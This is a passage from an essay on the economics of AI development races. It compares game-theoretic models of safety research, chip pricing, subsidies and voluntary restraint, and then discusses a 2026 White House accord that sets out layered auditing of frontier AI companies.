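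In Gan's calculation, making each month of safety research produce 25% more knowledge would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept racing at their original speed. But they would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements he tests, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. These figures, like all the others, depend on his assumptions, but they show that risk compensation can be substantial and still leave most of the benefit.

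A country deciding whether to share a safety method should therefore expect less protection than the method could provide. In the two-country example at the start, a method saved each country $4 billion when the other country used it. If the recipient's faster development cancelled 30% of that saving, sharing would still be worth $2.8 billion to the giver. That would justify sharing unless the method also greatly improved the rival's capability. If faster development cancelled all of the saving, the reason to share would disappear, so a careful government would want to know whether the recipient is already developing AI as fast as it can. Chinese developers who are short of chips may well be, which would leave them less room to speed up.

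### Cheaper chips and subsidies

Governments can also influence a race through the price of computing power. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety, $X_s$, and performance, $X_p$. The odds of avoiding a disaster are

$$s = \frac{A\,X_s^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the system's performance and $\theta$ measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. The other letters are constants. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, and chips become so cheap that a developer doubles both kinds of work. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If $\theta$ is 1.5, they fall by 16%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work can remove. More generally, dearer chips make the race safer only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$.

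Revenue from the chip tax that Charles Jones discussed could therefore pay for safety research whatever the value of $\theta$, but the higher chip price would itself reduce the danger only if stronger systems are much harder to make safe. Nobody has measured $\theta$ for frontier models.

A small subsidy for a single developer can make the whole race more dangerous, because competitors may cut their own precautions to keep up. If the subsidy is large enough, they can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can put its cheap computing power into safety. This result holds only if the prize has a fixed size. If the developer also wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake, it may use its advantage to move faster instead.

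Jensen and colleagues find that a government subsidy for the most careful company often backfires. The careless competitor responds by taking more risks, and the careful company may not be able to make up for them. Subsidizing the careless company sometimes works better because it relieves the pressure on the company most likely to cut corners, and the careful one doesn't react as badly to being behind. The researchers reached these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not prove them in general.

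The argument for one dominant developer conflicts with Stafford and Trager's pact, which works only if the laggard stays close enough to threaten a race. The developers in Jensen's model can't make a deal, so only a large lead relieves the competitive pressure. A government that believed no agreement with China was possible could use this to argue for export controls. But the model also implies that controls that slow China only a little could be worse than none.

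### When rivals slow down without a rule

Gan's laboratories never hold back for long enough to be safe, because each chooses its research share once and can't respond to what the others do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which takes up Amodei's call to pace the frontier. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances.

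Whether the firms race depends on the hazard they would face above the threshold, $\lambda$, and on three rates. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate $\alpha$, its rival's progress lowers it at the rate $\beta$, and safety advances at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. The simplest case has a constant hazard above the threshold:

- If $\lambda$ is less than $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm gains by breaking away.
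- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and restraint are both possible. Each firm does best by doing what the other does.
- If $\lambda$ is greater than $(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Even a firm whose rival always races gains by pausing now and then.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and the hazard is 0.3. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If it advances at 90% of their top speed, the limits are 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can hold back without anyone forcing them.

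In the middle range, the firms need to expect restraint from each other more than they need a regulator. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to race forever if the other stops holding back. This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that nobody faces such an opponent and that each side can influence what the other does.

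Better safety research thus makes Fudenberg and Koh's firms more restrained, but makes Gan's and Trager's go faster. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's model has a threshold below which development is safe. Better safety lets firms advance faster without crossing that threshold, so they have less to gain by crossing it. These firms speed up too, but only as fast as safety allows. In Gan's model, better safety makes each increase in speed less dangerous, so the laboratories go faster. Reality is probably closer to Gan's assumption for now, because no company can identify a level of capability below which its models are certain to be safe.

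The models also differ on whether fear of a larger catastrophe encourages restraint. A higher hazard makes restraint easier for Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that there is no such effect on companies or countries that are already racing. In his model every player loses the same amount in a disaster, whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting a rival do so. This follows if the rival will deploy regardless and is just as likely to cause a disaster, but not if a player's own caution makes the world safer, as it does in both of the other models.

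Fudenberg and Koh disagree most clearly with Armstrong about secrecy. When firms can hide their latest models for a while, a cheat can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if this delay is short enough. If safety advances at half of top speed, firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and the other numbers above stay the same, a hazard of 0.8 allows a delay about four times as long as a hazard of 0.6. Armstrong's teams make only one decision and use information to judge how many corners they can cut, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to catch cheating and respond. So reports on progress are most likely to help when companies can use them to enforce restraint, and most likely to do harm in an open race near the finish.

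### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from breaking into other computer systems.
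2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

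Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each company still decides how much capability research to do and gains as much as before from speeding up. This is true almost by definition in his model, because a company's speed depends only on its incentives and the accord changes none of them. His estimate of what the audits could achieve is more informative. Even if the audits led every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, which the accord doesn't require, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the companies would go faster, which would cancel about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

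The regular meetings may matter more than Gan's analysis suggests, because they give six competitors a place to share safety methods. A method developed once would then protect against mistakes at several companies. But the accord does not oblige anyone to share, and a company that found a safeguard that also made its models more useful would have a competitive reason to keep it secret.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests another possible use for outside auditors, who will see unreleased AI models. If they told competitors how capable those models were, a company could no longer build up a secret lead. The accord doesn't require auditors to make their results public. It also doesn't limit how fast companies can advance, so a competitor that learned of a lead now couldn't treat it as a breach and might try to catch up, as in Armstrong's model. Publishing capability levels would be a better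 idea once there was such a limit to enforce.

The accord leaves open whether its steps should later become law. A law would make the audits compulsory but, as Gan notes, each company could still choose its speed. An agreement among the companies to limit capability research would be harder to arrange. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and a joint decision to slow a product would probably raise more. The companies would therefore have good reason to want a government to set the limit.
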